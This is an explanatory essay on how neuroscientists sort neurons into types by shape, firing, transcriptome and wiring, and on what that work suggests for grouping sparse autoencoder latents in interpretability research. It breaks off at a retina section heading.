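# Neuronal cell types as a guide to grouping the features of neural networks

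## What is a neuronal cell type, and what is a feature of a neural network?

A neuronal cell type is a group of nerve cells that resemble each other, and differ from other nerve cells, in structure and function. Neuroscientists have sorted neurons into types since the nineteenth century, at first by shape and now largely by the genes the cells use. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how artificial neural networks compute their outputs, have a similar but newer task. They describe the inside of a network in terms of features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that the network represents. A large network has so many features that researchers usually have to group them to explain even one answer. There is no settled way to tell a good grouping of features from a bad one, but neuroscientists have worked on that kind of question for more than a century.

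### Neurons and their types

A neuron receives signals from other cells, mostly on a tree of branches called dendrites. If enough signals arrive together, the neuron fires, sending an electrical pulse down a longer fibre called the axon. At each synapse, where the axon contacts another cell, the neuron then releases a chemical that excites or inhibits that cell.

Most neurons work roughly like this, but they differ in almost every respect that anyone has measured. Some axons stay among neighbouring cells, while others cross to distant regions. Neurons also differ in how much input they need to fire, how long they keep firing, and which cells they contact. Although the neurons of one animal carry practically the same genes, each uses only some of them. To use a gene, a cell first copies it into RNA, so the amounts of the various RNA molecules in a cell (its transcriptome) show which genes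 it is using. *Identity crisis*, a 2026 review of cell typing, adds two criteria, a cell's location and the lineage of dividing cells from which it descends.

A grouping by one of these properties may predict nothing about the others. In the nineteenth century, Camillo Golgi divided the nerve cells of the cerebral cortex into those with long axons that had few side branches and those with short, heavily branched axons. He proposed that the long-axon cells served movement and the short-axon cells sensation. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* (2019) describes how Santiago Ramón y Cajal then found many long-axon cells in the sense organs and short-axon cells in every nerve centre, which showed that the two shapes existed but did not have the functions Golgi had proposed.

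Neuroscientists keep sorting neurons into types because a brain can have too many to examine one at a time. Human brains contain billions of neurons, and even the worm *C. elegans* has hundreds, according to *Open Frontiers in Neural Cell Type Investigations* (2022). If the members of a type are alike, a laboratory can study a small sample and expect the rest to behave in much the same way. Types also make experiments repeatable, because a second laboratory needs to find the same cells in another animal. One way to find them is with genetic tools that act only in cells using certain genes. Zeng, in a 2022 review of how to define cell types, credits such tools with the vast majority of what biologists know about the types and their functions.

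Zeng counts two classes of neuron in each well-studied area of the mouse cortex. Neurons in one class release glutamate, which excites other cells, and neurons in the other release GABA, which inhibits them. The glutamate class has nine subclasses and the GABA class has six, including Pvalb, which is named after a gene its members express. The level below the subclasses consists of t-types, which a computer finds by clustering cells with similar transcriptomes. Each area has about 110 t-types, some of them non-neuronal.

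Zeng acknowledges that the field has no standard definition of a cell type, and that how far the transcriptomic clusters correspond to true types is still an open question. One difficulty is that a cell can change without changing type. Its gene expression shifts with the time of day, with disease or with what the animal has been doing, and biologists call such a temporary condition a cell state. A transcriptome records gene expression at a single moment, so a tight cluster may be an ordinary type in an unusual state.

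### Units, features and latents

An artificial neural network is a calculation done in layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit is a single number. To compute it, the network multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds them up and, in many designs, replaces a negative result with zero. Most of the literature calls units "neurons", after the cells that inspired them. A language model does this calculation for every token, which is a word or piece of a word, so a layer of 512 units yields a list of 512 numbers per token, called the layer's activation.

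Some units in a neural network come close to representing one recognisable thing, while others, called polysemantic units, respond to several different things. Interpreting a network therefore takes more than labelling its units. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) documented units in an image classifier, InceptionV1, that detect curves at a particular angle. The same classifier has a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) reported a unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

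Many researchers therefore look for features in directions. A direction is a fixed set of proportions across the units of a layer, say three parts of unit 1 to four parts of unit 2, and a feature is present in an activation to the extent that the activation contains that mixture. A layer of *n* units can have at most *n* directions that are all at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use these extra directions to represent more features than they have units.

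Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect on purpose in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training tiny networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Sharing dimensions in this way causes interference, because one feature's activity looks like faint activity in its neighbours. The interference does little harm if features seldom occur together.

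Large language models may do the same, but this is less certain than the frequent use of the word "superposition" suggests. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class superposition in such models as a hypothesis, because polysemantic units can arise in other ways. Bricken and colleagues worked through one of these, using a single on-off unit and four features that never occur together, each followed by a different next token. If the unit fires for only one feature, the prediction error (cross-entropy loss) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the error drops to ln 2, about 0.7. Training would therefore favour a unit that fires for two features, even though nothing is in superposition.

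The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first, any function of the input, would include oddities such as "cat plus car". The second, any property that humans understand, would exclude a chemical regularity that a network learned before chemists discovered it. They leaned towards the third, a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated unit, but conceded that this definition was slightly circular.

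Researchers cannot read features off a network directly, so they estimate them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) the estimate and its target have separate names: the network has unknown "ground truth" features, and the researcher learns a dictionary of directions meant to approximate them. The tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of the larger one. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation into a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from that list. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, and the reconstruction has the form

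activation ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

where *d*ᵢ is the direction of latent *i*, of length 1, *f*ᵢ is how active that latent is on the token, and *b* is a constant offset. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the *f*ᵢ, and the penalty is what keeps most latents at zero.

A small invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a layer has two units and an SAE has three latents with no offset: one for French text, with direction (1, 0), one for legal text, with direction (0.6, 0.8), and one for recipes, with direction (−0.6, 0.8). On a word in a French contract the layer's activation is (2.2, 1.6), and

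1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6).

The French latent has an activation of 1, the legal latent 2, and the recipe latent 0. Unit 1 has a value of 2.2, of which 1 comes from the French latent and 1.2 from the legal latent, so it would look polysemantic if viewed on its own.

But the same activation also equals 3.4 × (1, 0) + 2 × (−0.6, 0.8), which would make the text a French recipe. Each sum is exact and uses two latents. The penalty favors the contract reading because its latent activities add up to 3, compared with 5.4 for the recipe reading. Barez and colleagues describe other SAEs that drop the penalty and cap the number of active latents; a cap of two would not by itself distinguish the readings. More generally, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that an SAE supplies a sparse set of directions that reconstructs the activations well, but does not establish that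 it is the only such set.

### Why explanations need groups

A sparse description can still have many active latents. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a relative of the SAE called the cross-layer transcoder, which predicts what parts of the network compute instead of rewriting a single activation. (They call its entries "features" because they think the word better conveys their role in the computation, but I count them as latents here.) About a hundred latents are active at each token, and there can be millions of connections among them even for a short prompt. Pruning the least influential parts of a diagram of these connections cut the number of latents and other nodes roughly tenfold and lost about 20% of the behaviour explained. That often still left hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, which is too many for a person to take in.

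Much of the excess consists of near-duplicates. One prompt from Ameisen and colleagues names a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and gives the first letter of its acronym, N, which the model completes with "DAG". Three latents are active on the word "Digital", each for the word in a different case or context. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three latents push the same later latents in the same direction. Ameisen and colleagues therefore merged the three into one node, which they call a supernode. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses such mergers to produce a readable diagram of how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the diagram, a Dallas group excites a Texas group, which together with a "capital" group leads to "Austin". The transcoder behind the diagram has 30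 million latents.

The two sorting problems line up as follows.

| | Neurons in a brain | Latents from a network |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers sort | Cells | Directions in a fitted dictionary |
| What they measure | Shape, firing, connections, transcriptome, location | Inputs that activate the latent, outputs it promotes, its direction, its connections to other latents |
| What groups they form | Classes, subclasses, t-types | Families, hierarchies, supernodes |
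| What they do with the groups | Find the same cells again, predict the properties of unexamined members, target a type in an experiment | Shorten the explanation of a behaviour, predict what happens when they suppress the whole group |

How latents are grouped may depend on the prompt, whereas neuroscientists do not expect a Pvalb neuron's type to depend on the question they are asking. In the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues merged the three "Digital" latents, but they might have had reason to keep them apart on a prompt about capitalisation.

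### Where the comparison comes from

The link between features and cells goes back to *Zoom In*, in which Olah and colleagues compared interpretability to early microscopy, when Robert Hooke's drawings first showed people cells. They called their own programme a kind of "cellular biology of deep learning" and modelled its three founding claims on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Their first claim was that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, as Schwann had said cells are of living things. The other two were that features connect into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Schwann's third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong, and Olah and colleagues gave this as a reason to state bold claims early and find out whether they are true.

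*Zoom In* likens features to cells, but it does not liken families of features to cell types. It defines a family as a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing, such as curves at different angles, and it thanks the vision scientist Brian Wandell for stressing the importance of families in 2019. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) repeats that features are to networks roughly what cells are to organisms, but it does not compare families to cell types either. More recently, Deng and Jin borrowed methods from neuroscience in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* (2026). They took 16,384 latents from each layer of two small language models, recorded which were active together and analysed the resulting networks with tools made for brains. Such borrowing is older than *Zoom In*. Barez and colleagues trace the SAE to research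 in the 1990s that broke natural images into sparse components and found that these resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex.

Lindsey and colleagues repeat the comparison with cells but warn against taking it too literally, because cells are well defined while the notion of a feature is still fuzzy and changes as the tools improve. A neuron is a physical object that exists before anyone sorts it, so two neuroscientists who disagree about its type can at least agree that they are looking at one cell. A latent, by contrast, is the output of a fitted model. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 units and obtained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, depending on the size they had chosen beforehand. A network's units do exist before any analysis, as neurons do, but researchers turned to latents because of polysemantic units.

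None of this makes latents arbitrary. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas group in the original model, the model named the capitals of other states. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, but they found similar latents in different models and took this as a sign that features have some existence beyond any one model. Still, an interpretability researcher who doubts a group of latents has to question the latents as well as the grouping, while a neuroscientist who doubts a cell type can take the cells as given.

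## How do neuroscientists sort neurons into types?

Neuroscientists may assign the same cell to different types depending on whether they classify it by its shape or by the genes it expresses. Shape was the main guide for about a century. Since the mid-2010s, the largest catalogues have come from clustering neurons by their transcriptomes, while smaller projects have sorted them by how they fire or, in the fruit fly, by which cells they contact.

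### Sorting by eye

The earliest stains showed little of a neuron beyond its cell body, so anatomists sorted the cells of the cortex by outline, as triangular, spindle-shaped, or small and irregular. Golgi's stain showed almost the whole cell, and he assigned functions to neurons according to whether their axons were long or short. Cajal rejected those functions but kept the two groups as anatomical classes, and neuroscientists now call the short-axon cells interneurons. DeFelipe, López-Cruz and colleagues (2013) recount this history in *New insights into the classification and nomenclature of cortical GABAergic interneurons* and add that another century of description had still not produced a list of types that everyone accepted.

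The trouble was especially clear among cortical interneurons that release GABA. Anatomists agree on a few of these, such as the chandelier cell, whose axon ends in short vertical rows of swellings that look like candlesticks. Other names have referred to different cells in different laboratories. Some researchers called a neuron a "double bouquet cell" if it had two tufts of dendrites, whatever its axon looked like. Others reserved the name for neurons whose axon descends in a tight bundle like a horse's tail, including some without the two tufts.

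In 2005 a group of specialists met in Petilla, Cajal's home town in Spain, and agreed on a common vocabulary for these cells, which they published in 2008. The Petilla terminology covers anatomy, molecules and firing. The anatomical scheme sorts cells mainly by whether their axons contact the start of the target cell's axon, the area around its body, or its dendrites. The molecular scheme has five main groups, defined by marker molecules such as parvalbumin, the product of the gene Pvalb. The firing scheme has six main types, including cells that fire fast and steadily and cells that gradually slow down.

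The Petilla terminology gave researchers common terms for describing neurons, but they still had no agreed classification. This was partly because finding out which part of another cell an axon contacts takes extra work, nobody knew what most of the common marker molecules did for the cell, and firing depends heavily on the conditions of the experiment. Yuste, Hawrylycz and colleagues (2020), in *A community-based transcriptomics classification and nomenclature of neocortical cell types*, also blame the small samples of the time, dozens or at most hundreds of neurons. Researchers also could not agree on which kind of measurement to base a classification on.

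DeFelipe and colleagues then measured how much experts disagreed. They wanted what they called a gardener's classification, after a contrast that the neurologist John Hughlings Jackson drew in 1874 between gardeners, who arrange plants by their use, and botanists, who arrange them to organise what is known and guide further research. They chose this approach because too little was known about how development and evolution produce the shapes of interneurons.

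On a website, 42 experts looked at pictures of 320 interneurons from six kinds of mammal and answered six questions about each. Five were about visible properties:

- whether the axon stays mostly within one layer of the cortex;
- whether it stays within 300 micrometres of the cell body sideways;
- whether the dendrites lie in the middle of the axon's branches;
- whether the axon heads up, down or both ways (for some cells only);
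- whether the picture is complete enough to classify the cell at all.

For the remaining question, the experts chose the cell's type from a list of nine names plus "other". On a scale where 1 would mean that every pair of experts always gave the same answer, agreement was above 0.7 for each visible property but below 0.5 for type.

Some agreement comes about by luck, so DeFelipe and colleagues also calculated a corrected score, Fleiss' pi:

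π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance matters most when nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose that experts call 90% of pictures complete. Two experts who answered at random in that proportion would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them, so an observed agreement of 85% would give a π of (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. The question about completeness roughly followed this pattern, with the highest raw agreement and the lowest corrected score. After correction, experts agreed most on whether the axon goes up or down, moderately on the layer, the sideways spread and the position of the dendrites, and poorly on the type.

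*Classification of GABAergic interneurons by leading neuroscientists* (Mihaljević, Benavides-Piccione and colleagues, 2019) contains the full data. The experts agreed strongly on two types, the chandelier cell and the Martinotti cell (whose axon climbs and branches a second time higher up), but little on most of the others. Although all of them could consult written definitions, those who chose "other" supplied 251 different names. So the experts largely saw the same traits in a picture but disagreed about which combinations of traits made a type.

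The experiment had flaws. Ten of the cells were shown upside down, which matters when the direction of the axon helps define a type, and 43 were labeled with the wrong brain area. No expert saw the same cell twice, so the data cannot cleanly separate disagreement between experts from inconsistency within one. Other evidence partly fills this gap. DeFelipe and colleagues found that researchers often renamed cells from their own earlier papers, and that the person who first named some "neurogliaform" cells later considered them unclassifiable. Mihaljević and colleagues found more consistency in another set of cells, where four experts matched their own earlier label 91 times out of 104. But that comparison counted several kinds of basket cell as one type, which makes a match easier.

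DeFelipe and colleagues designed their study for neurons, but the same design would also work for the latents of a neural network. Several people could read the inputs that activate a latent and independently judge what properties it has and which family it belongs to. They could agree on the properties without agreeing on the families.

### Clustering transcriptomes

Yuste and colleagues proposed classifying cortical cells mainly by their transcriptomes. Sequencing measures thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells, and any laboratory can repeat it. Genes also help determine a cell's shape and electrical behaviour, so its transcriptome should carry information about both. Transcriptomes also show which genes researchers could use to target a type. Under this proposal, a type is a statistical cluster of cells with similar gene expression, and its members need not all share a short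 list of markers.

*A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types in the whole mouse brain* (Yao, van Velthoven et al., 2023) shows how researchers arrive at such clusters. The team cut regions out of the brains of 317 mice, digested the tissue to separate the cells, and attached a molecular barcode to each cell's RNA. They then sequenced the RNA and used the barcodes to identify which cell each molecule came from. This gave them a table with a row for each of about 7 million cells and a column for each gene.

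Neuroscientists can take the cell as given, but they have to check its measured transcriptome. A damaged cell leaks RNA, and two cells that stick together under one barcode (a doublet) produce a mixed transcriptome that could be mistaken for a new, intermediate type. For most kinds of neuron, Yao and colleagues discarded cells in which they detected fewer than 2,000 genes. They also set a minimum for the combined activity of 62 genes that are highly active in healthy cells, and a maximum for a score that estimates how likely a transcriptome is to come from a doublet. These cut-offs removed 43% of the cells sequenced with the newer of two chemical kits and 29% of those sequenced with the older one, leaving about 4.3 million cells.

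Some bad rows passed the filters and formed their own clusters. Yao and colleagues identified more than 1,100 of these noise clusters before they merged the data from the two kits. One test flagged a cluster as a possible doublet if it expressed the distinctive genes of two others. The team made an exception when those two were close relatives, because the cluster might be a real transitional type. They settled borderline cases by inspection. Strict filtering can also remove real large neurons, which break easily when the tissue is taken apart. Yao and colleagues warn that the atlas may lack some midbrain and hindbrain types or not fully separate them.

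The program next reduced the number of columns. Many genes vary too little from cell to cell to help separate types, so it kept the most variable ones. It then applied principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated measurements with fewer weighted sums that preserve most of the variation. Analysts must decide how many genes and how many sums to keep.

The program then built a graph by linking each cell to the cells most similar to it. It weighted each link by the number of neighbours the two cells share, divided by the total number of different neighbours they have between them. If two cells have ten neighbours each and share six, the weight is 6/14, or about 0.43. The Leiden algorithm then divided the graph into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. A setting called the resolution controls how finely the algorithm divides the graph.

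One round of clustering finds only broad groups, because genes that distinguish two types of Pvalb neuron may hardly stand out in a data set that also contains blood vessels and the cerebellum. The program therefore chose new variable genes within each cluster and split it again, repeating this until it could split no further.

Repeated splitting can go too far, so the program also merged clusters that were too alike. For Yao and colleagues two clusters were different enough if at least eight genes were clearly "on" in one and mostly "off" in the other. A gene counted if it met four conditions:

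- its expression differed at least twofold;
- the difference was statistically significant;
- at least 40% of the cells in one cluster used it (50% with the newer kit);
- the share of cells using it was more than 70% lower in the other cluster.

For example, a gene that 60% of the cells use in one cluster and 15% in the other would meet the last condition, since (60 − 15)/60 is 75%. If 20% of the cells in the second cluster used it, the drop would be 67% and the gene would not count. The number eight came from a scoring rule in which each gene could contribute up to 20 points and a pair of clusters needed 150.

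The clustering ran automatically, but people had chosen these numbers, and Yao and colleagues did not use them everywhere. Some clusters of hindbrain neurons and of astrocytes (a kind of non-neuronal cell) looked too varied when the team checked where their cells lay in the brain. The team clustered those cells again with a required score of 80, and the new clusters had more distinct locations. This was a sensible reason to relax the threshold, but it means that the atlas's final count of 5,322 clusters does not follow from a single standard for how different clusters must be.

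Yao and colleagues built a tree by sorting their clusters into larger groups. They did this once with all 8,460 genes that distinguished one cluster from another, and once with only the 534 of those genes that encode transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. They chose the transcription factors because the result fitted better with what biologists already knew about cell types, their locations and their lineage. Grouping at low resolution produced 48 groups, and at high resolution 240. The team then examined the groups by eye, split some and merged others, and ended up with 34 classes and 338 subclasses. Clustering again within each subclass produced 1,201 supertypes, a level between the subclasses and the clusters. Because existing knowledge helped shape the upper levels of the tree, the tree's agreement with that knowledge is weaker evidence than it would otherwise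 be.

The atlas contains about 4 million cells. To test how distinct its groups are, Yao and colleagues hid a fifth of the cells at a time, trained a classifier on the rest, and predicted the group of each hidden cell. Median accuracy was 0.98 for subclasses and 0.87 for clusters. With only 500 genes, overall accuracy was 97.2% for subclasses and 76.6% for clusters, so using fewer genes mainly reduced accuracy for clusters. However, the hidden cells had helped to define the groups, and a classifier can learn to reproduce a boundary that the clustering method imposed on the data.

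The cells' locations in the brain provide better support. The team mapped about 4.3 million more cells using a second technique, which detects RNA in thin slices of brain without separating the cells. Every subclass had its own pattern of locations, and subclasses with similar transcriptomes tended to lie near each other. Location had influenced some of the manual adjustments, but the original clustering was based on gene expression.

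They also checked whether changes in cell state over the day had created false types. About 1.1 million of the 7 million cells came from mice in the dark phase, and body-clock genes were clearly expressed at different levels in these cells. Yet no cluster consisted of dark-phase cells alone, so the time of day had not created false types. This check doesn't rule out false types created by other states, such as disease or recent experience. Yao and colleagues also caution that some clusters may not be true cell types, and that no tree can show all the ways the clusters are related.

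### Why the number of types has grown

The number of transcriptomic types has risen steeply, partly because researchers have sampled more of the brain. A fairer comparison keeps to one region. In 2016, Tasic and colleagues published a catalogue of the mouse visual cortex that had 49 types, based on 1,679 cells, according to *Revealing cellular and molecular complexity of the central nervous system*, a review of single-cell sequencing. Of these types, 23 were GABAergic, whereas conventional methods had found four subclasses of interneuron. In 2018, Tasic and colleagues published a second catalogue, which also included a motor area. It covered 22,439 neurons, 13,491 of them from the visual cortex, according to *Single-cell transcriptomic evidence for dense intracortical neuropeptide networks*, which reanalyses the data. The number of GABAergic types had risen to 60.

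Larger samples lead to more types in two ways. First, they can include enough cells of a rare type to form a cluster. A type that makes up one cell in a thousand would have contributed about two cells to the first catalogue and about 13 to the visual cortex part of the second. Yao and colleagues required at least four cells per cluster with one kit and ten with the other, so two cells would have been too few under either rule. Second, larger samples make small differences statistically significant, so an analyst can split a group that used to look uniform. Only the first way clearly amounts to finding cells that earlier researchers had missed.

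The number of types need not keep rising if researchers require stronger evidence for each one. *A transcriptomic and epigenomic cell atlas of the mouse primary motor cortex* (2021) profiled more than 500,000 cells, measuring gene expression in some and chemical marks on the DNA in others, and looked for types that recurred across measurements and methods of analysis. It reported a little over 56 neuronal types that replicated well, from more than 20 times as many cells as Tasic and colleagues used in 2018.

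### Clustering by firing and shape

Computers can also cluster neurons by electrical behaviour and shape, although these data take far longer to collect. Gouwens, Sorensen and colleagues (2019) did this in *Classification of electrophysiological and morphological types in mouse visual cortex*. They sealed a glass pipette onto one neuron at a time in a living slice of brain, injected currents and recorded the voltage. A tracer spread from the pipette through the cell during the recording, which let them stain the cell later and trace its branches. They recorded from 1,938 neurons and traced 461 of them.

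From each recording they extracted 13 sets of measurements, such as the shape of the electrical pulse and how the voltage changed between pulses, and condensed these into about 55 numbers per cell. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as overlapping bell-shaped clusters, and merged clusters that overlapped too much. They repeated the analysis on random subsets of the cells and merged clusters that did not reappear reliably.

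This produced 17 electrical types, or e-types, four excitatory and 13 inhibitory. Gouwens and colleagues had first separated the excitatory from the inhibitory neurons by whether their dendrites had spines. When they clustered all the neurons together, they got 14 e-types, one of which mixed the two classes. Separating the classes first changed the resulting types, but it is easy to defend because hardly any neuroscientist would accept a type that contains both excitatory and inhibitory cells.

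The types also differed from those that experts had defined. An earlier study of rat cortex had defined types by whether a cell fires in bursts or starts firing late. Some of the new e-types had a larger share of bursting or late-starting cells than others, but neither behaviour separated one type from another. Part of the difference may be due to the animals, since the rats were two weeks old and the mice were adults.

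Clustering by shape gave 38 types, and clustering by shape and firing together gave 46, which the team called me-types. The joint count seems to have been the least stable. In a conference abstract a year earlier, Gouwens, Sorensen and colleagues (2018) had reported 112 me-types, though their counts by firing (17) and by shape (35) were almost the same as in the later paper.

Of the 46 me-types, 26 were GABAergic, compared with 60 GABAergic t-types in the same area. Gouwens, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) tried to explain this gap in *Integrated Morphoelectric and Transcriptomic Classification of Cortical GABAergic Cells*. They used Patch-seq, in which the experimenter records from a neuron with a pipette, then draws some of the cell's contents into it and sequences the RNA. They obtained good electrical and transcriptomic data from 4,270 interneurons and traced the branches of 517.

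A pipette can pick up RNA from neighbouring cells and miss some of the RNA in its target. The team therefore matched each Patch-seq transcriptome to the 2018 tree instead of clustering the transcriptomes from scratch. They started at the trunk and chose the better-matching branch at every fork. They rated 2,955 matches as highly consistent, 900 as moderately consistent, and the rest inconsistent. A second matching method, which ignored the tree, chose the same t-type for 79% of the highly consistent cells and usually a similar one for the others.

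Many t-types also differed in properties other than gene expression. Most lay at particular depths in the cortex, and some shared a layer but occupied only its upper or lower part. To compare firing, Gouwens and colleagues tested whether two statistical distributions described the cells in pairs of t-types significantly better than one. For most pairs they did, and most of the exceptions were closely related t-types. But a significant difference between two groups does not mean that their members can always be told apart. Some t-types varied so much electrically that their cells were scattered among those of other subclasses.

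The team combined all the measurements and arrived at 28 "met-types" (morphological, electrical and transcriptomic). Within these types, the three kinds of property go together and can predict one another. The best way to tell the types apart is by which layers of the cortex their axons reach. The counts for GABAergic neurons in the mouse visual cortex compare as follows.

| What the researchers clustered | GABAergic types | Study |
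|---|---|---|
| Transcriptomes | 23 | Tasic and colleagues, 2016 |
| Transcriptomes, larger sample | 60 | Tasic and colleagues, 2018 |
| Firing | 13 | Gouwens and colleagues, 2019 |
| Firing and shape | 26 | Gouwens and colleagues, 2019 |
| Transcriptome, firing and shape | 28 | Gouwens and colleagues, 2020 |

There are more than twice as many t-types as met-types, so several t-types must often share one combination of shape and firing. These t-types may differ in something nobody measured, such as how they respond to a hormone, or they may divide the cells too finely. *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex* (Scala, Kobak and colleagues, 2020) reports Patch-seq results that bear on whether such fine types have boundaries at all.

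In some tissues, though, transcriptomes fit other measurements well, and the same types seem to show up whatever one measures. Bipolar cells in the mouse retina fall into 15 types, and Yuste and colleagues describe the match between sequencing, recordings of activity and electron microscopy as essentially perfect. In the cortex, the match is better for broad subclasses than for the finest divisions.

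### A mismatch in the human cortex

Excitatory neurons in the upper layers of the human cortex group less neatly. In *Electrophysiological classification of human layer 2–3 pyramidal neurons reveals subtype-specific synaptic interactions*, Planert, Mittermaier and colleagues (2025) measured 15 electrical properties of 901 neurons in tissue that surgeons had removed from 23 people with epilepsy. They found four e-types. The largest, with 445 cells, had slow, low pulses. The smallest had 27 cells, which tended to begin firing with a quick pair of pulses. A different clustering method, set to look for four groups, produced very similar ones.

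Earlier researchers had divided such neurons into five t-types. Planert and colleagues had no transcriptomes for their own cells, so they trained a classifier on the earlier data to predict a neuron's t-type from eight electrical properties, then applied it to the new recordings. Most of the predicted t-types contained cells from all four e-types. The classifier assigned 39% of all the neurons to a single t-type, including 67% of the smallest e-type and 40% of the largest. Planert and colleagues concluded that there was no simple correspondence between the two classifications.

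This is weaker evidence than a Patch-seq study would be. The classifier was right for only 64% of the cells in the earlier data, so many of the predicted t-types are probably wrong. The predictions also came from electrical properties, so the comparison is between two ways of dividing up electrical behaviour and cannot show which genes these cells were using. The conclusion still agrees with the earlier study, which found that firing was a poor guide to t-type in these layers.

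The e-types are not arbitrary, though, because they helped predict how neurons connect, which had played no part in the clustering. Planert and colleagues recorded from up to ten neurons at once, stimulated each in turn and looked for responses in the others. Hard-to-excite neurons received connections from 21% of the fast-pulse neurons tested with them but sent connections to only 12%. The difference also held when the team compared patients one by one. An e-type can therefore help predict a neuron's place in the circuit, whether or not it matches a t-type. Planert and colleagues suggest that e-types may not match t-types because the amounts of protein in a cell may not follow its RNA closely, or because e-types are functional states or gradients that cut across t-types.

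### Sorting by wiring

Researchers can sort fruit fly neurons by their connections, because they have a connectome, a map of every neuron and synapse in the fly's nervous system. They make it by imaging thin sections under an electron microscope and using software to trace each cell from one section to the next. Neurons belong to the same type if they receive input from the same types of cell and send output to the same types. This definition is circular, since it depends on already knowing the partners' types, but researchers can start with provisional types and revise them as they map more connections.

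The method has worked best in the fly's visual system, where the same small circuit repeats across the eye and every type has many copies to compare. *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026) reports that a map of one optic lobe (the visual brain region behind each eye) revealed about 350 types of visual neuron that were missing from earlier literature.

Researchers have also used wiring to find subtypes that anatomists had missed. Anatomists knew of two subtypes of a neuron called Dm3, whose branches seemed to lie at random across the fly's optic lobe. After researchers identified a third subtype from its connections, they saw that the branches of each subtype line up with one axis of the eye's hexagonal grid. They predicted from the connections of the three subtypes that these neurons help the fly detect shapes and edges, and later recordings from living flies confirmed the prediction.

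Researchers found another pair of subtypes, TuTuA1 and TuTuA2, because their wiring is a mirror image. TuTuA1 takes input from a visual neuron called LC10a and inhibits a related one, LC10c, while TuTuA2 takes input from LC10c and inhibits LC10a. This looks like a switch between two channels of information about small moving objects, such as other flies. Neurons linked to aggression connect to the same circuit, and when experimenters triggered aggressive behaviour artificially, it depended on the switch. In both cases, researchers defined a type by its wiring, predicted what it does and then tested the prediction. That supports the type better than any measure of how neatly the data cluster.

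Typing neurons by their wiring, as Kyllmann and Keesey describe in animals, is close to what Ameisen and colleagues did when they merged the three "Digital" latents by their effects on later latents. One difference is that a fly's connections are there whatever the fly is doing, while the links in a diagram for one prompt are specific to that prompt.

A connectome records only one animal at one moment, and only a few adult flies have been mapped so far. The number of synapses between two neurons does not directly measure how strongly one affects the other, and the map omits chemical signals that spread beyond the synapse. A connectome also does not settle how finely to divide neurons into types. Kyllmann and Keesey expect "lumpers" and "splitters" to keep disagreeing about this, partly because they want different things. A theorist may need only excitatory and inhibitory neurons, while an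 experimenter wants types small enough to target with the available genetic tools.

### Keeping a catalogue that can change

If types depend on thresholds, samples and methods, a catalogue of them has to record how researchers defined each one. The BRAIN Initiative Cell Atlas Network, a consortium of more than 700 researchers, does this as part of its work cataloguing brain cells in humans, other primates and mice. It has sequencing data on 17 million cells from the basal ganglia alone, a group of structures deep in the brain. *A layered standards framework for integrating single-cell and spatial omics data* (Ray, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's rules for data.

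The usual file formats store a table of cells and genes with a label for each cell. According to Ray and colleagues, these formats have no formal place for the version of a taxonomy, for new types that are still provisional, or for the evidence behind a type. The consortium's format adds these and links each type to standard vocabularies. Other standards record where a piece of tissue came from and how it was processed before sequencing. With this information, a laboratory can match its own cells to a particular version of the taxonomy, and a later reader can find out what a name meant at the time, which nobody could do for "double bouquet cell". The format lets researchers withdraw or divide a cluster without losing track of the cells that were in it, but it does not establish which clusters are real types.

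## Are neuronal types discrete, or do they shade into one another?

A clustering program returns groups whether or not there are gaps between them. Two t-types may differ clearly on average but still have a run of intermediate cells between them, so the border could just as well lie somewhere else. Neuroscientists call types discrete when few or no cells lie between them, and call them a continuum when cells fill the whole range.

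Researchers disagree about how much of the brain's variety is discrete and how much is continuous. Zeng compares cell types to species. In this account, a new type arises when an existing type duplicates and the copies diverge, and each type keeps its identity through its own set of transcription factors. This suggests a tree of separate types, although Zeng accepts that neighbours on its lowest branches often shade into one another. Scala and colleagues go further and argue that a complete inventory of types may be unattainable, because types may not be separate in the way chemical elements are. The question was still open in September 2026. Kampa and Maffei (2026), in *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology*, listed the definition of a cell type among the field's unresolved debates.

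### Regular spacing in the retina

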